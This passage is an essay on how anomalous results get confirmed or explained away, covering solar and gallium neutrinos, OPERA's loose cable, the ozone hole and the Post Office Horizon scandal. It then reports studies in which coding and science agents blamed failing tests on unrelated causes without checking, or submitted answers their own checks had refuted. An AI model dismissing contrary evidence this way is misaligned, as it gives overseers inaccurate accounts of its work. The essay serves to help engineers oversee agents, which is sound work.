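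An engineer can combine Davis's method with Sudbury's. Suppose every order in a shop should carry a discount, and an agent predicts 300 orders a day. The log shows only 100 discounted orders, and the agent says the log is losing records. A colleague can place some discounted test orders, without telling the agent or the engineer how many, to see whether the log records them all. If it does, the engineer can count every order in the same log, discounted or not. If the total is 100, the agent's prediction was wrong, but if it is 300, the orders are arriving and two thirds of them are losing their discount before they are logged.

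### Were the doubters unreasonable in 1970?

Someone who doubted the experiment in 1970 had fair grounds. Davis had reported an upper limit of 3 SNU and no signal he could distinguish from the background. Nobody had repeated his work, and two other experimenters, Frederick Reines and Tom Jenkins, had abandoned their own searches after hearing his result. He had recovered the added argon and passed the neutron test, but the trial with 500 atoms was two years away and the chlorine-36 test was eight years away. Surprising neutrino results can come from faulty equipment, as physicists found in 2011, when a loose cable helped make neutrinos appear to travel faster than light.

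Doubting the prediction was at least as sensible. New measurements had brought it down from about 50 SNU in 1963 to 6 by July 1969, and Bahcall (1969), in *Neutrinos from the Sun*, estimated that the new figure was still uncertain by a factor of two or three. Using a different measurement of one reaction would have lowered it to 3 and removed most or all of the conflict. Bahcall concluded that the result didn't contradict general ideas about the sun's interior. A cautious reader could have decided there wasn't yet a definite anomaly to explain.

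The original version of oscillation required the types of neutrino to mix much more strongly than quarks do, which most theorists thought unlikely. Bahcall called oscillation the most imaginative of the proposals and said it could not be lightly dismissed.

An explanation can deserve to be ranked last at first and still become the most likely one if evidence keeps counting against its rivals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a physicist in 1970 gave a 40% chance to a faulty experiment, 55% to a faulty solar model and 5% to neutrino oscillation, and that a faulty experiment had only a one in twenty chance of passing all of Davis's later tests. Once the experiment passed them, the chance that it was faulty would fall to about 3%, while the solar model would rise to 89% and oscillation to only 8%. If a faulty solar model then had a one in twenty chance of surviving the vibration measurements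 and the comparisons between detectors, and it did survive them, oscillation would rise to 51%.

### The gallium shortfall in 2026

The small deficit in the gallium calibrations has persisted. To study it, physicists at the Baksan laboratory in Russia built an experiment called BEST, with a very strong chromium source at the centre of two nested zones of liquid gallium. Barčot, Serao and Capolupo (2026), in *Neutrino Anomalies and Tensions*, give the counts as 0.79 ± 0.05 of the expected number in the inner zone and 0.77 ± 0.05 in the outer. Elliott and Robertson (2026), in *Gallium anomaly and solar neutrinos*, use slightly different assumptions about gallium and combine these results with the four earlier measurements to get an overall ratio of about 0.82. The deficit is too large to be explained by chance.

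Many physicists knew that neutrinos change type and suspected that it was happening again. Within a metre or so of the source, some of the electron neutrinos might be turning into a fourth, "sterile" type that no detector can register directly. The loss could then have varied with distance, but the two zones showed no significant difference. That doesn't rule out a sterile type, because the neutrinos might switch back and forth so quickly that the variation averages out inside each zone.

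The bigger problem is that the effect would have to be stronger than other data allow. *Testing the three massive neutrino paradigm* (2026) reports that the fourth type would need a share of about 10% in the mixture, while other neutrino data cap it at between 2.5% and 4.5%. If the switching averages out, a 10% share would hide about 18% of the neutrinos, close to the shortfall in the gallium experiments. A share at the cap would hide only about 5% to 9%. Reactor experiments, the German neutrino-mass experiment KATRIN and measurements of solar neutrinos all count against the larger share. *The νEYE Neutrino Telescope* (2026) adds that a 2025 result from MicroBooNE, an American accelerator experiment, disfavours a single sterile neutrino. *Reassessing the gallium anomaly using self-consistent electron wave functions* (2025) explains that physicists were still considering the idea because nobody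 had found a plausible alternative.

Cadeddu and Cargioli (2025) offered a possible explanation in *Possible solution to the gallium anomaly moving beyond the leptonic wave function factorization*. Physicists usually use the reverse process, in which germanium decays into gallium, to calculate how readily gallium captures neutrinos. The calculation treats the nucleus and the electron as separate factors. Without that separation, and with a suitable description of the nucleus, the expected number of captures can fall enough to remove the shortfall.

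The weak point was the description of the nucleus, which had been fitted to the measurements it was supposed to explain. Castillo, Frycz and Menéndez (2026), in *Possible Solution to the Gallium Anomaly?*, instead calculated it from nuclear theory in nine ways. Every version left the prediction about 20% above the measured count. The fitted descriptions were 100 to 1,000 times larger in scale than the calculated ones, with positive and negative parts that had to cancel almost exactly.

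Elliott and Robertson tested the gallium calculation by using the sun as the source. Other detectors have now measured the sun's neutrinos well enough to predict the rate in gallium, including the effect of oscillation. The predicted rate is 67.5 SNU, and the gallium experiments measured 66.1 ± 3.1. Elliott and Robertson conclude that the shortfall isn't explained by errors in the capture calculation or in the extraction and counting of germanium. The evidence is good but not overwhelming, because the ratio of measured to predicted rates is 0.98 for the sun and 0.82 for the sources, a difference of only about three times the combined uncertainty.

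By late 2026, physicists had an unexplained discrepancy of about 20% and good arguments against each of the leading explanations. Barčot and colleagues point to a test that avoids gallium, in which physicists would measure a similar artificial source by counting its neutrinos' collisions with electrons. A normal count would give them reason to suspect the gallium experiments again. If the count were also about 20% too low, either the sources would be weaker than physicists think or the neutrinos really would be disappearing.

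## A loose cable, flagged satellite data and a defended accounting system

The shortage of solar neutrinos survived every check on Davis's detector, but in 2011 a badly connected cable made neutrinos seem to travel faster than light in an experiment in Italy. The physicists traced the result to their timing equipment by showing that its faults shifted the measurement by the amount and in the direction needed to explain it. A real anomaly, the Antarctic ozone hole, took longer to confirm because an automatic filter rejected many of the readings and a trusted ground station reported incorrect values. In Britain, the Post Office blamed accounting shortfalls on the people who ran its branches, while its supplier held records that could have cleared them.

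### Neutrinos that arrived 58 nanoseconds early

OPERA was a neutrino detector under a mountain at Gran Sasso in central Italy. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent it a beam of neutrinos from 730 km away. Light covers that distance in about 2.4 million nanoseconds (billionths of a second). In September 2011 the OPERA team announced that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner. In November it revised the figure to 58, with a statistical uncertainty of 8 and a similar allowance for errors in the method. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, nothing can travel faster than light, so either the theory or the measurement was wrong.

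Physicists had good reasons to suspect the measurement. Neutrinos from a star that exploded in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion. OPERA's excess was about 10,000 times larger, although its neutrinos had much higher energies. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow also calculated that faster-than-light neutrinos should lose energy by giving off pairs of particles. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, looked for these pairs and found none. Still, physicists could have used a general suspicion of the timing to dismiss any unwelcome result. Nobody had yet named a fault that would make neutrinos look early, let alone by 58 nanoseconds.

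The team spent the autumn rechecking its analysis. CERN also sent the neutrinos in pulses about 3 nanoseconds long instead of 10,500, so that the physicists could match each neutrino to its own pulse. The neutrinos still appeared to arrive early by nearly the same amount. This ruled out many mistakes in the statistics, but the new measurement used the same clock and cables as the old one, so it would have repeated any error they caused.

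In December the team remeasured the delay along the 8.3 km optical fibre that carried a timing signal from a GPS clock on the surface to OPERA's master clock underground. The physicist Matt Strassler points out in *OPERA* (Strassler, 2012) that nobody had repeated this measurement since 2007. The delay had grown by 73 nanoseconds because the fibre was not fully screwed in. Less light was reaching the box that turned each pulse into an electrical signal, so the voltage took longer to reach the level that triggered the clock. This put OPERA's clock behind, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive 73 nanoseconds early.

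The team also found a fault with the opposite effect. The master clock ran fast by about one part in eight million, and the surface signal reset it every 0.6 seconds. By the end of each cycle it had gained 74 nanoseconds, so a neutrino could seem up to 74 nanoseconds late, depending on when in the cycle it arrived.

When the news came out in February 2012, many reports said the team had tightened a loose wire and the 60 nanoseconds had disappeared. Strassler (2012), in *Why the Curtain Has Not Fallen on OPERA*, objected that nobody knew this yet. CERN's statement, reprinted in Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012), described two possible faults. One would have made the neutrinos look early and the other late, and the team didn't yet know how large either error had been during the experiment. Strassler also found it odd that a plug anyone could have knocked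 would give the same error for three years.

CERN's beam happened to deliver most of the neutrinos near the start of the clock's cycle, before the fast clock had drifted far. If they had arrived evenly throughout the cycle, the clock would have made them look 37 nanoseconds late on average, and the two faults together would have made them look only 36 nanoseconds early, well short of the reported 58. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) allowed for both faults in the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* and found the neutrinos 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and about 8 more from the method. The corrections removed about 51 of the 58 nanoseconds, and the remainder was too small to suggest that the neutrinos had travelled faster than light.

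### Checking the fault with muons

The team still had to show that the fibre had been badly connected throughout the experiment. A photograph showed the bad connection in October 2011, but the neutrino data went back to 2009.

Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, answered this without using CERN's neutrinos. Cosmic rays produce particles called muons, and a few very energetic ones cross the mountain almost horizontally in a direction where the rock is thin. Between 2007 and 2012, OPERA and then LVD, a detector about 160 metres away with its own timing system, recorded 306 of these muons. The gap between the two times should have stayed the same. It averaged 595 nanoseconds until August 2008, then 668 nanoseconds, and 595 again in early 2012, after the team had fixed the connection.

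The difference, 73 ± 9 nanoseconds, matched the fibre's extra delay, and the period covered all the neutrino data. The muons also showed OPERA's clock drifting by about 114 nanoseconds per second, close to the 124 that the team had measured directly. Only nine of the muons came from 2012, and the average for summer 2008 fell between the two levels, which leaves the start of the fault slightly uncertain. But the match is hard to attribute to chance, since the muons did not depend on the distance to Geneva or the statistics of the beam.

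ICARUS had meanwhile timed some of the same short pulses. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reports seven neutrinos that arrived on average 0.3 nanoseconds early, with uncertainties of 4.9 from the small number and 9.0 from the method. ICARUS relied on OPERA's survey of the distance and on the same GPS link to CERN, so it could have shared an error in either. But it had its own connection to the surface clock, so the disagreement between the two results pointed to a fault inside OPERA. In May 2012 ICARUS timed 25 more neutrinos. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) gives their average as 0.10 nanoseconds early, with uncertainties of 0.67 and 2.39. Silicon Republic reported that the measurements from all four experiments timing neutrinos at Gran Sasso now agreed with the speed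 of light.

Strassler thinks the team's detective work deserves respect but is mystified that nobody checked the timing chain before the announcement. He suggests the team was busy with questions from outside physicists, who could point to possible errors in the theory or the statistics but could hardly have guessed that a plug was loose.

An engineer can hold an agent's explanation to the same standard. Suppose the bank records £60 less for a day's 2,000 orders than the agent's sales report, and the agent attributes the gap to rounding. Rounding each order to the nearest penny changes it by at most half a penny, so rounding can explain no more than £10 of the gap. If the agent attributes the gap to refunds that its report left out, the explanation fits the direction of the gap, because refunds would lower the bank's figure. The engineer can then add up the refunds and check whether they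 come to £60.

### The ozone readings outside the expected range

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a large fall in ozone above their station at Halley Bay, occurring only in September and October, the Antarctic spring. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. The measurements contradicted scientists' forecast that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would reduce this ozone by only about 1% a decade worldwide. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978, so people asked why NASA hadn't announced the fall first.

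*OZ6. The Loss of '84 and the Surprise of '85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, gives the popular account that NASA's scientists had programmed their computer to ignore readings outside the expected range, and found the low ones only when they went back through the full record. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) give a different account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. Both are NASA scientists, and Pawan Bhartia was first author of the 1985 conference paper that presented the first satellite map of the hole.

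Bhartia and McPeters say the computer program estimated total ozone using 21 standard profiles, which describe how ozone varies with height. The totals in these profiles ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of ozone overhead. The program couldn't reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. The popular story is right that a large amount of Antarctic data from September and October 1983 was rejected as a result. But Bhartia and McPeters say the team found the problem within hours and analyzed it within days, well before Farman's paper appeared.

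Processing was running about nine months late, so the team first saw these readings in June 1984. They suspected a fault in the satellite, which had outlived its planned one-year life, but soon ruled that out. They then compared its readings with those from the American station at the South Pole, which they had long trusted. The station's figures looked normal and showed about twice as much ozone as the satellite's.

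The station's figures were wrong. Bhartia and McPeters attributed them to a probable operator error, and the station's scientists later withdrew them. Measurements from Halley Bay would have supported the satellite, but the British had not sent them to the international archive that NASA was using. In October 1984 the South Pole station sent NASA new readings directly, and these agreed with the satellite. The team submitted a summary to a conference that December and presented its map there in August 1985, showing that the loss extended over the whole continent. NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, says that satellites have detected the loss every late winter and early spring since the early 1980s.

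Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own organisation more than thirty years later, so their account calls for some caution. But the date they give for the summary strongly supports their account, because if the team submitted it five months before Farman's paper, it could not have learned of the low readings from that paper.

NASA also missed an earlier chance. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia, reporting values of about 200 units at Halley Bay and asking whether satellite data could confirm them. The centre passed the letter to a scientist there, but no record shows that it reached the satellite team in Maryland. The letter might not have helped much, since the team hadn't yet processed that season's data. Satellites had also occasionally recorded values near 200 over Antarctica since 1970, so a single low reading was less surprising than a fall from one spring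 to the next.

### Filters that hide a pattern

A filter that checks readings one at a time can't detect a trend like this, but counting its rejections might reveal it. Random instrument faults would tend to produce bad readings in many places, while NASA's program was rejecting large numbers from one region in one season. The team could go back to these readings because the program had flagged them without erasing them. They then extended the standard profiles downwards so the program could handle lower totals. The new profiles were rough, but later maps made with better ones look much the same.

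Suppose an AI agent writes a script to clean up the shop's sales data, and the script drops every order under £1 as a recording error. If a faulty discount code sets some totals to zero, the script will delete the orders that would reveal the fault, and the agent can correctly report that the remaining data look fine. The engineer could have the script move rejected orders to a separate file and count them by date and discount code. A few scattered rejections would probably be harmless, but several hundred with the same code would not.

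The South Pole readings raise a harder problem, because the NASA team did what careful people should do and still got the wrong answer. When two instruments disagree, the one with the better reputation may be wrong. Waiting for more data was reasonable and delayed the team by a few months. Checking a third source might have been quicker. Halley Bay had the measurements, and a scientist at Japan's Syowa station had reported unusually low ozone at a conference in 1984, though hardly anyone noticed.

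### Horizon and the branch shortfalls

Around 2000 the British Post Office moved its branches to Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran. Subpostmasters, most of them self-employed, managed the branches. When a branch had less money than Horizon had calculated, the Post Office generally made the subpostmaster pay the difference. It took Horizon's figures as correct and blamed the shortfalls on carelessness or theft. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's data.

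A group of 555 subpostmasters sued, and Mr Justice Fraser ruled on the system's reliability in December 2019. The High Court of Justice's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the faults he found and the years when they affected branches. In the main judgment, which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) has published, Fraser concluded that the original version of Horizon was not robust. He found its replacement better, but still not reliable enough to justify the Post Office's confidence. The experts for both sides agreed that the version in use by 2019 was far more robust.

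Fujitsu's engineers had known about some of the faults for a long time. In February 2006 one wrote that a problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fujitsu's internal records include cases where staff ruled out a mistake by the branch but closed the report under a misleading code. Fujitsu sometimes attributed a fault to the user even when engineers from the maintenance company Romec or the Post Office's own auditors had seen it happen. Its staff also debated whether to tell the Post Office or the subpostmasters about particular bugs.

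The Post Office often answered individual complaints by saying that the events could not have happened. Fraser called the Post Office's attitude "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". One subpostmaster, Mr Latif, said he had followed the normal steps to move £2,000 from one terminal to another and the money had vanished from the accounts. A Post Office witness replied that this was impossible if he had followed the steps. Her answer assumed that the software worked, which was the point in dispute. The Post Office had trusted Latif to train other subpostmasters, and his experience closely resembled a bug that Fujitsu had already recorded.

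The dispute over remote access went much the same way. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that staff there could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses said in writing that this was impossible, and the Post Office's computer expert accepted their word and declared that Roll could not have done it. Shortly before the trial, the witnesses admitted that Roll was right, but the expert didn't change his opinion. Fraser found that Fujitsu had tried to hide these powers from the court. He also found that it might not have fully disclosed them even to the Post Office, which had therefore misled the public. So the Post Office may have sincerely repeated some explanations that Fujitsu knew were false.

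The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, found that some Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that the data were always accurate.

### Who held the records

Horizon kept an audit record of everything that happened in a branch, including every key the staff pressed. Nobody was supposed to change this record once it was written, so it was the best available evidence in a dispute. Fujitsu held the record, so the Post Office had to request extracts, and Fujitsu charged apparently several hundred pounds for each request above a yearly allowance. The Post Office usually relied instead on a separate set of management data, which was easier to get but sometimes wrong.

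A dispute at a branch in Lepton, in the north of England, shows how much this mattered. In October 2012 a customer paid a telephone bill of £76.09 there. The management data showed that the subpostmaster had reversed the payment, and the Post Office billed him for the money. He paid, but he denied reversing anything and hired a forensic accountant. When a Fujitsu engineer finally checked the audit record, it showed that the subpostmaster was telling the truth. Fraser noted that nobody would have discovered the error if the subpostmaster had paid and let the matter drop.

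The Post Office argued that opening the audit record for every accounting correction would be slow and disproportionately expensive. Fraser agreed about routine corrections, for which the management data were usually enough. But he could think of no sensible reason to leave the record unread when a subpostmaster disputed the figures, especially before a prosecution. This seems a fair standard for other systems too, because it reserves the full check for cases where the routine one is in doubt.

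An AI agent that runs the tests and writes the only report on its own work has similar control over the evidence. The engineer can have the test system save its full output where the agent can't edit it, and read that output whenever the agent blames a test. Even an honest summary of the log is more like the Post Office's management data.

### Twelve complaints or one

Each subpostmaster could see only a small part of Horizon. Many of them later said that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having the same trouble. To see how strongly this would weigh against a bug, suppose that there are 10,000 branches and that, in an ordinary year, staff mistakes make money seem to vanish during a transfer in about two of them. If Horizon has a certain bug, the number rises to about twelve. Suppose also that an investigator starts with a 1% chance that the bug exists. (All these figures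 are invented.)

A subpostmaster who knows only about the complaint from one particular branch has weak evidence. The bug makes that complaint six times as likely, which raises the probability of the bug from 1% to about 6%, so a mistake still looks like the better explanation. The Post Office could dismiss all twelve complaints this way, one at a time, with some justification for each. But twelve complaints in a year are about 100,000 times more likely with the bug than without it, so together they raise the probability of the bug from 1% to 99.9%.

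A false assurance that nobody else has complained withholds this evidence and also supplies false evidence against the bug. If only one branch in 10,000 really had the problem that year, the probability of the bug would fall to about three in a million. Subpostmasters who believed the helpline therefore had good reason to doubt themselves.

The calculation assumes that the mistakes happen independently and that somebody knows their usual rate. Publicity can prompt complaints that people wouldn't otherwise have made, so a sudden rise doesn't always mean a new fault. The details of the complaints help identify a real fault, because unrelated mistakes are unlikely to produce the same odd sequence of events in many branches. A team that uses coding agents could keep one list of every failure an agent has called unrelated, with the test and the error message. Ten engineers might each accept that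 a payment test is unreliable, and only the list would show that all ten failures began in the same week.

The Post Office's lawyers also argued from Horizon's overall reliability. They suggested to the claimants' expert that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money in the branch accounts through a bug. Neither the expert nor Fraser accepted this, given how many incidents Fujitsu had recorded. Even if losses from bugs were that rare, a bug could still explain a particular shortfall, because theft by a previously trusted subpostmaster is also rare. Once a shortfall has appeared, an investigator needs to compare the chance that a bug caused it with the chance that theft or a mistake did. The fact that most branches balance their accounts in most months is little help in making that comparison.

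The Post Office's expert counted subpostmasters' checks of their own accounts among Horizon's most important safeguards. Fraser rejected this, partly because nobody had told the subpostmasters about the known bugs. The checks were also a poor safeguard if the Post Office treated subpostmasters' reports as evidence of their own mistakes.

### The presumption that computers work

English law made the shortfalls harder to challenge in court. Until 2000, prosecutors who wanted to rely on a computer's records had to show that it had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't. The evidence of Horizon's faults was mostly in Fujitsu's error logs. Fujitsu didn't hand over about 5,000 entries from one set of these logs until September 2019, months after the High Court trial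 had ended.

In 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds of the convictions at once, but some cases fell outside it. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefits fraud, with the Post Office's support, and that critics were still complaining in July 2026 that its review of those cases was too slow. The law also left the presumption about computers in place, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. One difficulty is that courts rely every day on routine records from phones, cameras and breath-testing machines. Making prosecutors prove each device reliable could slow down many cases in which nobody disputes the data.

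## What AI agents say when a check contradicts them

Establishing how often the Post Office's explanations had been wrong took a long trial. Researchers can study coding agents more quickly, because an agent leaves a record of every command it ran and message it wrote. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, used such records to count how often agents explain away a failing test.

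The FeatureArc benchmark gives an agent a real software project and one feature to build in 2 to 10 stages. In one task, the first stage adds a command that starts a job, the second adds a command that also waits for the job to finish, and the third lets the job accept files. The agent keeps the same workspace throughout and can run any tests it likes. Hidden tests check each stage when the agent finishes it, but nobody tells the agent the result. Ten agents each attempted all 73 tasks, which have 263 stages in total, for 2,630 stage attempts.

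In 367 of those attempts, the agent stopped working after its last test run failed. In 321 of the 367 (87.5%), it wrote that the failure was unrelated to its change or predated it. It had first run the same test on the code from the start of the stage in only 23 of those 321. Tencent's own agent, Hunyuan 4 Preview, dismissed 44 of its 46 final failures and ran this baseline test for five of them.

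Three AI models read the record of each attempt and labelled what the agent had done, citing a passage for every label. A majority vote decided each label, and Yunlong Wang, the first author, settled the cases where all three disagreed. Wang also labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' answers. The two sets of labels agreed on why the agent had stopped in 165 of those stages, and on whether the agent had evidence for its dismissal in 41 of the 44 cases where both found a dismissal. One of the labelling models, Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also one of the ten agents tested, though the other two could outvote it. Some labels are probably wrong, but a baseline run is easy to spot in a list of commands, so the finding that agents rarely ran one seems reliable.

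### Dismissals that did no harm

The 87.5% does not measure how often the explanations were wrong. When an agent's last test run had failed, the new feature still passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time, only slightly less often than the 52.7% when the last run had passed. About half of the features were faulty across all attempts, and a failing final test run raised that chance only to about 55%. An overseer who rejected every stage that ended with a failing test run would have rejected about 166 working features to catch 201 faulty ones.

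The agents' own tests were therefore a weak check on their work, probably for three reasons. An agent usually keeps editing when it recognises the mistake behind a failing test, so the failures left at the end tend to be ones it could not connect to its work. The tasks also ran without internet access, so any old test that needed a network connection would have failed whatever the agent did. Finally, if an agent misreads the instructions, the mistake can affect both its tests and its code.

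The hidden tests can't show how many of the 321 dismissals were true. A dismissal may be wrong even if the feature works, because the change may have broken something else, and it may be right even if the feature is faulty, because the failing test may have concerned another part of the program.

An overseer would most like to know how often agents dismiss failures that their own work caused. The counts give only a minimum for this rate, which depends on how many of the 367 failures the agents caused. If they caused half, they must have dismissed at least about 75% of those, even if they also dismissed every failure they didn't cause. If they caused a quarter, they dismissed at least half of those. If they caused only one in eight, every dismissal could have been correct.

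On a long job, a "pre-existing" failure can also be the agent's own fault, because from the second stage onwards the starting code already contains the agent's earlier work. Wang and colleagues found that defects from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of failures in later ones, and that agents overlooked an earlier failure about 95% of the time. If an agent changed the shop's tax rules on Monday and its discounts on Tuesday, a baseline run on Monday night's code could rule out the discounts as the cause of a failure without revealing that the agent's tax change caused it. To find that out, the engineer also needs a run on the code from before the agent's first edit.

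A failing test gives the overseer something to ask about, but an agent's own tests often pass even when its work is wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* found that, across ten models, 59% of unsuccessful attempts came after the agent's own tests had passed. In FeatureArc, agents that had failed one stage ended the next stage with a passing test 713 times, but the new feature worked in only 24.5% of those cases.

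The FeatureArc labels record what an agent wrote and which commands it ran. They can't show that an agent knew its explanation was false, and none of the other studies below measures intent either.

### Contradictions in scientific work

Failing software tests are a narrow kind of contrary evidence. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight kinds of scientific task, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution, working out a hidden electrical circuit and simulating molecules. They ran the agents more than 25,000 times and analysed the reasoning in 626 of those runs. An AI model labelled each reasoning step as, for instance, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief, and drew links between the steps. The researchers then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns.

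In 68% of the analysed runs, the agent collected evidence that it never used. In 26%, it revised a belief after evidence had refuted it. Neither figure is as bad as it sounds. A run counts toward the 68% even if only one result went unused, so an agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer of the three models, left evidence unused in 81% of its runs, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. The 26% is a share of all runs, including any in which the agent's first idea was right and nothing refuted it.

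A less prominent count, of how often agents left a contradiction unaddressed, is closer to the overseer's problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 neither revised its belief nor offered an alternative after a contradiction in 23% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude revised a belief after a refutation in 41% of runs, so ignoring a contradiction was not its usual response, although a single run can contain both patterns.

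In one run, Claude correctly objected to its own answer and then dismissed the objection. The task was to identify a molecule from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, in which a peak's position depends on where hydrogen atoms sit in the molecule and its size depends on how many there are. Claude proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a peak for six hydrogens at position 1.46, while the real spectrum had a peak for only three at 1.43. Claude wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, explaining that simulations are approximations and can have errors.

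That is true in general, and an imperfect simulation could easily misplace a peak by 0.03. But the six hydrogens come from counting the atoms in the proposed structure, and a better simulation would still give six. The excuse explains the small discrepancy but not the large one. The OPERA physicists had to show that their loose fibre could produce an error of the right size, and the agent's explanation would have failed a similar test.

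The labels need some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5, which produced them, was also one of the models under study. Three experts reviewed its labels on 25 runs and agreed with 95.7% of them, but they were checking existing labels, which is easier than producing their own. The labels also capture only what an agent wrote down. In another example, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file while setting up a simulation, and Ríos-García and colleagues say that it never revised this belief. But a later version of its script pointed to a file inside the folder, so it had apparently corrected the mistake without writing that it had done so.

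The three models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The FeatureArc agents are much more capable, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to current systems.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tried to help the agents by replaying the first steps of a successful run before letting them continue. This worked in the more routine tasks. In the tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, it helped only when the agents received nearly the whole successful run.

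### Evidence without a prediction

It is hard to tell from a record of someone's reasoning where it went wrong, especially if nobody knows which evidence should have decided the matter. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing the systems their agents studied. Each was a simulated organism with 20 genes, three outside signals and three visible traits. The researchers added one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block genes in a limited number of experiments. It then had to name the fault before it could try to cure the organism.

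Seven models each investigated 60 organisms, and all seven were better at curing than at diagnosing. Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. Changing a gene further down the chain can restore the traits without repairing the fault. Similarly, a coding agent can make the email test pass by correcting the total in the email without fixing the faulty discount calculation.

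Because the researchers knew how each organism worked, they could simulate every possible experiment under every possible fault. They used this to identify discriminating tests, which are experiments whose results would differ between the true fault and a rival that also fitted the first observations. At least one such test was available for 43 organisms. In 91% of the sessions on these organisms, the agent ran one before giving its diagnosis, but the diagnosis was right in only 30% of those sessions.

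The agents typically ran 16 more experiments after first seeing the contradictory evidence, so they had time to act on it. In one session, an agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. All three results fit the true fault better than they fit G008. The agent ran another 14 experiments and still concluded that G008 was at fault.

To find the weak step, Gogleva and colleagues showed the models single results along with two possible faults and the result predicted for each. Six of the seven models picked the right fault every time, and the seventh was right 97% of the time. Most also correctly dropped a hypothesis the researchers had assigned them when the result contradicted it. The models then read full records of real sessions, with a median of 22 experiments. With the predictions for both faults included, they were right in 88% to 100% of cases, so they could find the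 decisive result in a long log. When the researchers removed the predictions and left only the names of the two faults, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%, compared with about 50% for picking at random.

These models could recognise a contradiction when told what each explanation implied, but they often failed to work out the implications themselves. Many false dismissals may therefore be honest mistakes. An agent that hasn't worked out what a faulty discount would do to the email has no reason to see the wrong total as evidence against its code. An engineer who knows the shop could easily help by telling the agent what each explanation predicts.

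However, the agents had a harder task than the engineer does. An engineer can often read the code, but nobody gave the agents the formula that governed the organisms, so a person might have struggled to predict the results too.

Agents that got the diagnosis right had usually tested the true cause in both directions, raising its activity once and lowering it once. Agents were right in 71% of sessions where they did this and in 4% of sessions where they changed its activity in only one direction. Testing both ways may not have caused the success, since an agent that already suspected the right gene would naturally test it more. The method resembles how chemists tested polywater, by both adding and removing the suspected impurity.

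The models also made the opposite mistake of reading too much into inconclusive results. On 43 results, the two faults predicted nearly the same thing, so the right answer was that the result couldn't distinguish them. The models gave that answer only 30% to 53% of the time and otherwise usually picked the fault whose prediction was slightly closer. When they had a hypothesis to defend, they abandoned it in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases. So an agent may be wrong to drop its explanation as soon as an engineer shows it a failing test.

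### Looking for agreement

An agent can also avoid contrary evidence by choosing tests that are unlikely to produce any. In the organism experiments, 24.1% of the tests agents chose were discriminating, compared with 19.2% of randomly chosen tests.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, studied this habit with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, which they tried to discover by testing other sets of three numbers. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes and learns little. Trying 1, 2, 3 also gets a yes, but it refutes the guess. People whose first announced rule was correct had tried 1.79 sets that broke their current guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for everyone else.

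Jhaveri and colleagues tested eleven models, counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two. Every model tried more sets that fitted its guess than sets that broke it. The ratio of breaking sets to fitting sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and models with higher ratios tended to solve more puzzles.

Two instructions borrowed from research on people helped some of the models. One was to make the next set opposite to the last in some respect. The other was to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and the rule for everything that broke it. Among the models that reasoned at length before answering, the instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Among those that answered directly, the first instruction raised it from about 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to about 13%. The models were again fairly old, and included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

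An example that fits a guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower than the guess, so trying such examples is not always a mistake. Later psychologists criticised Wason's interpretation for this reason. But the hidden rules in these puzzles were mostly broad, so such examples were usually weak tests. An agent that blames the mail server runs a similarly weak test if it only searches the log for more server errors.

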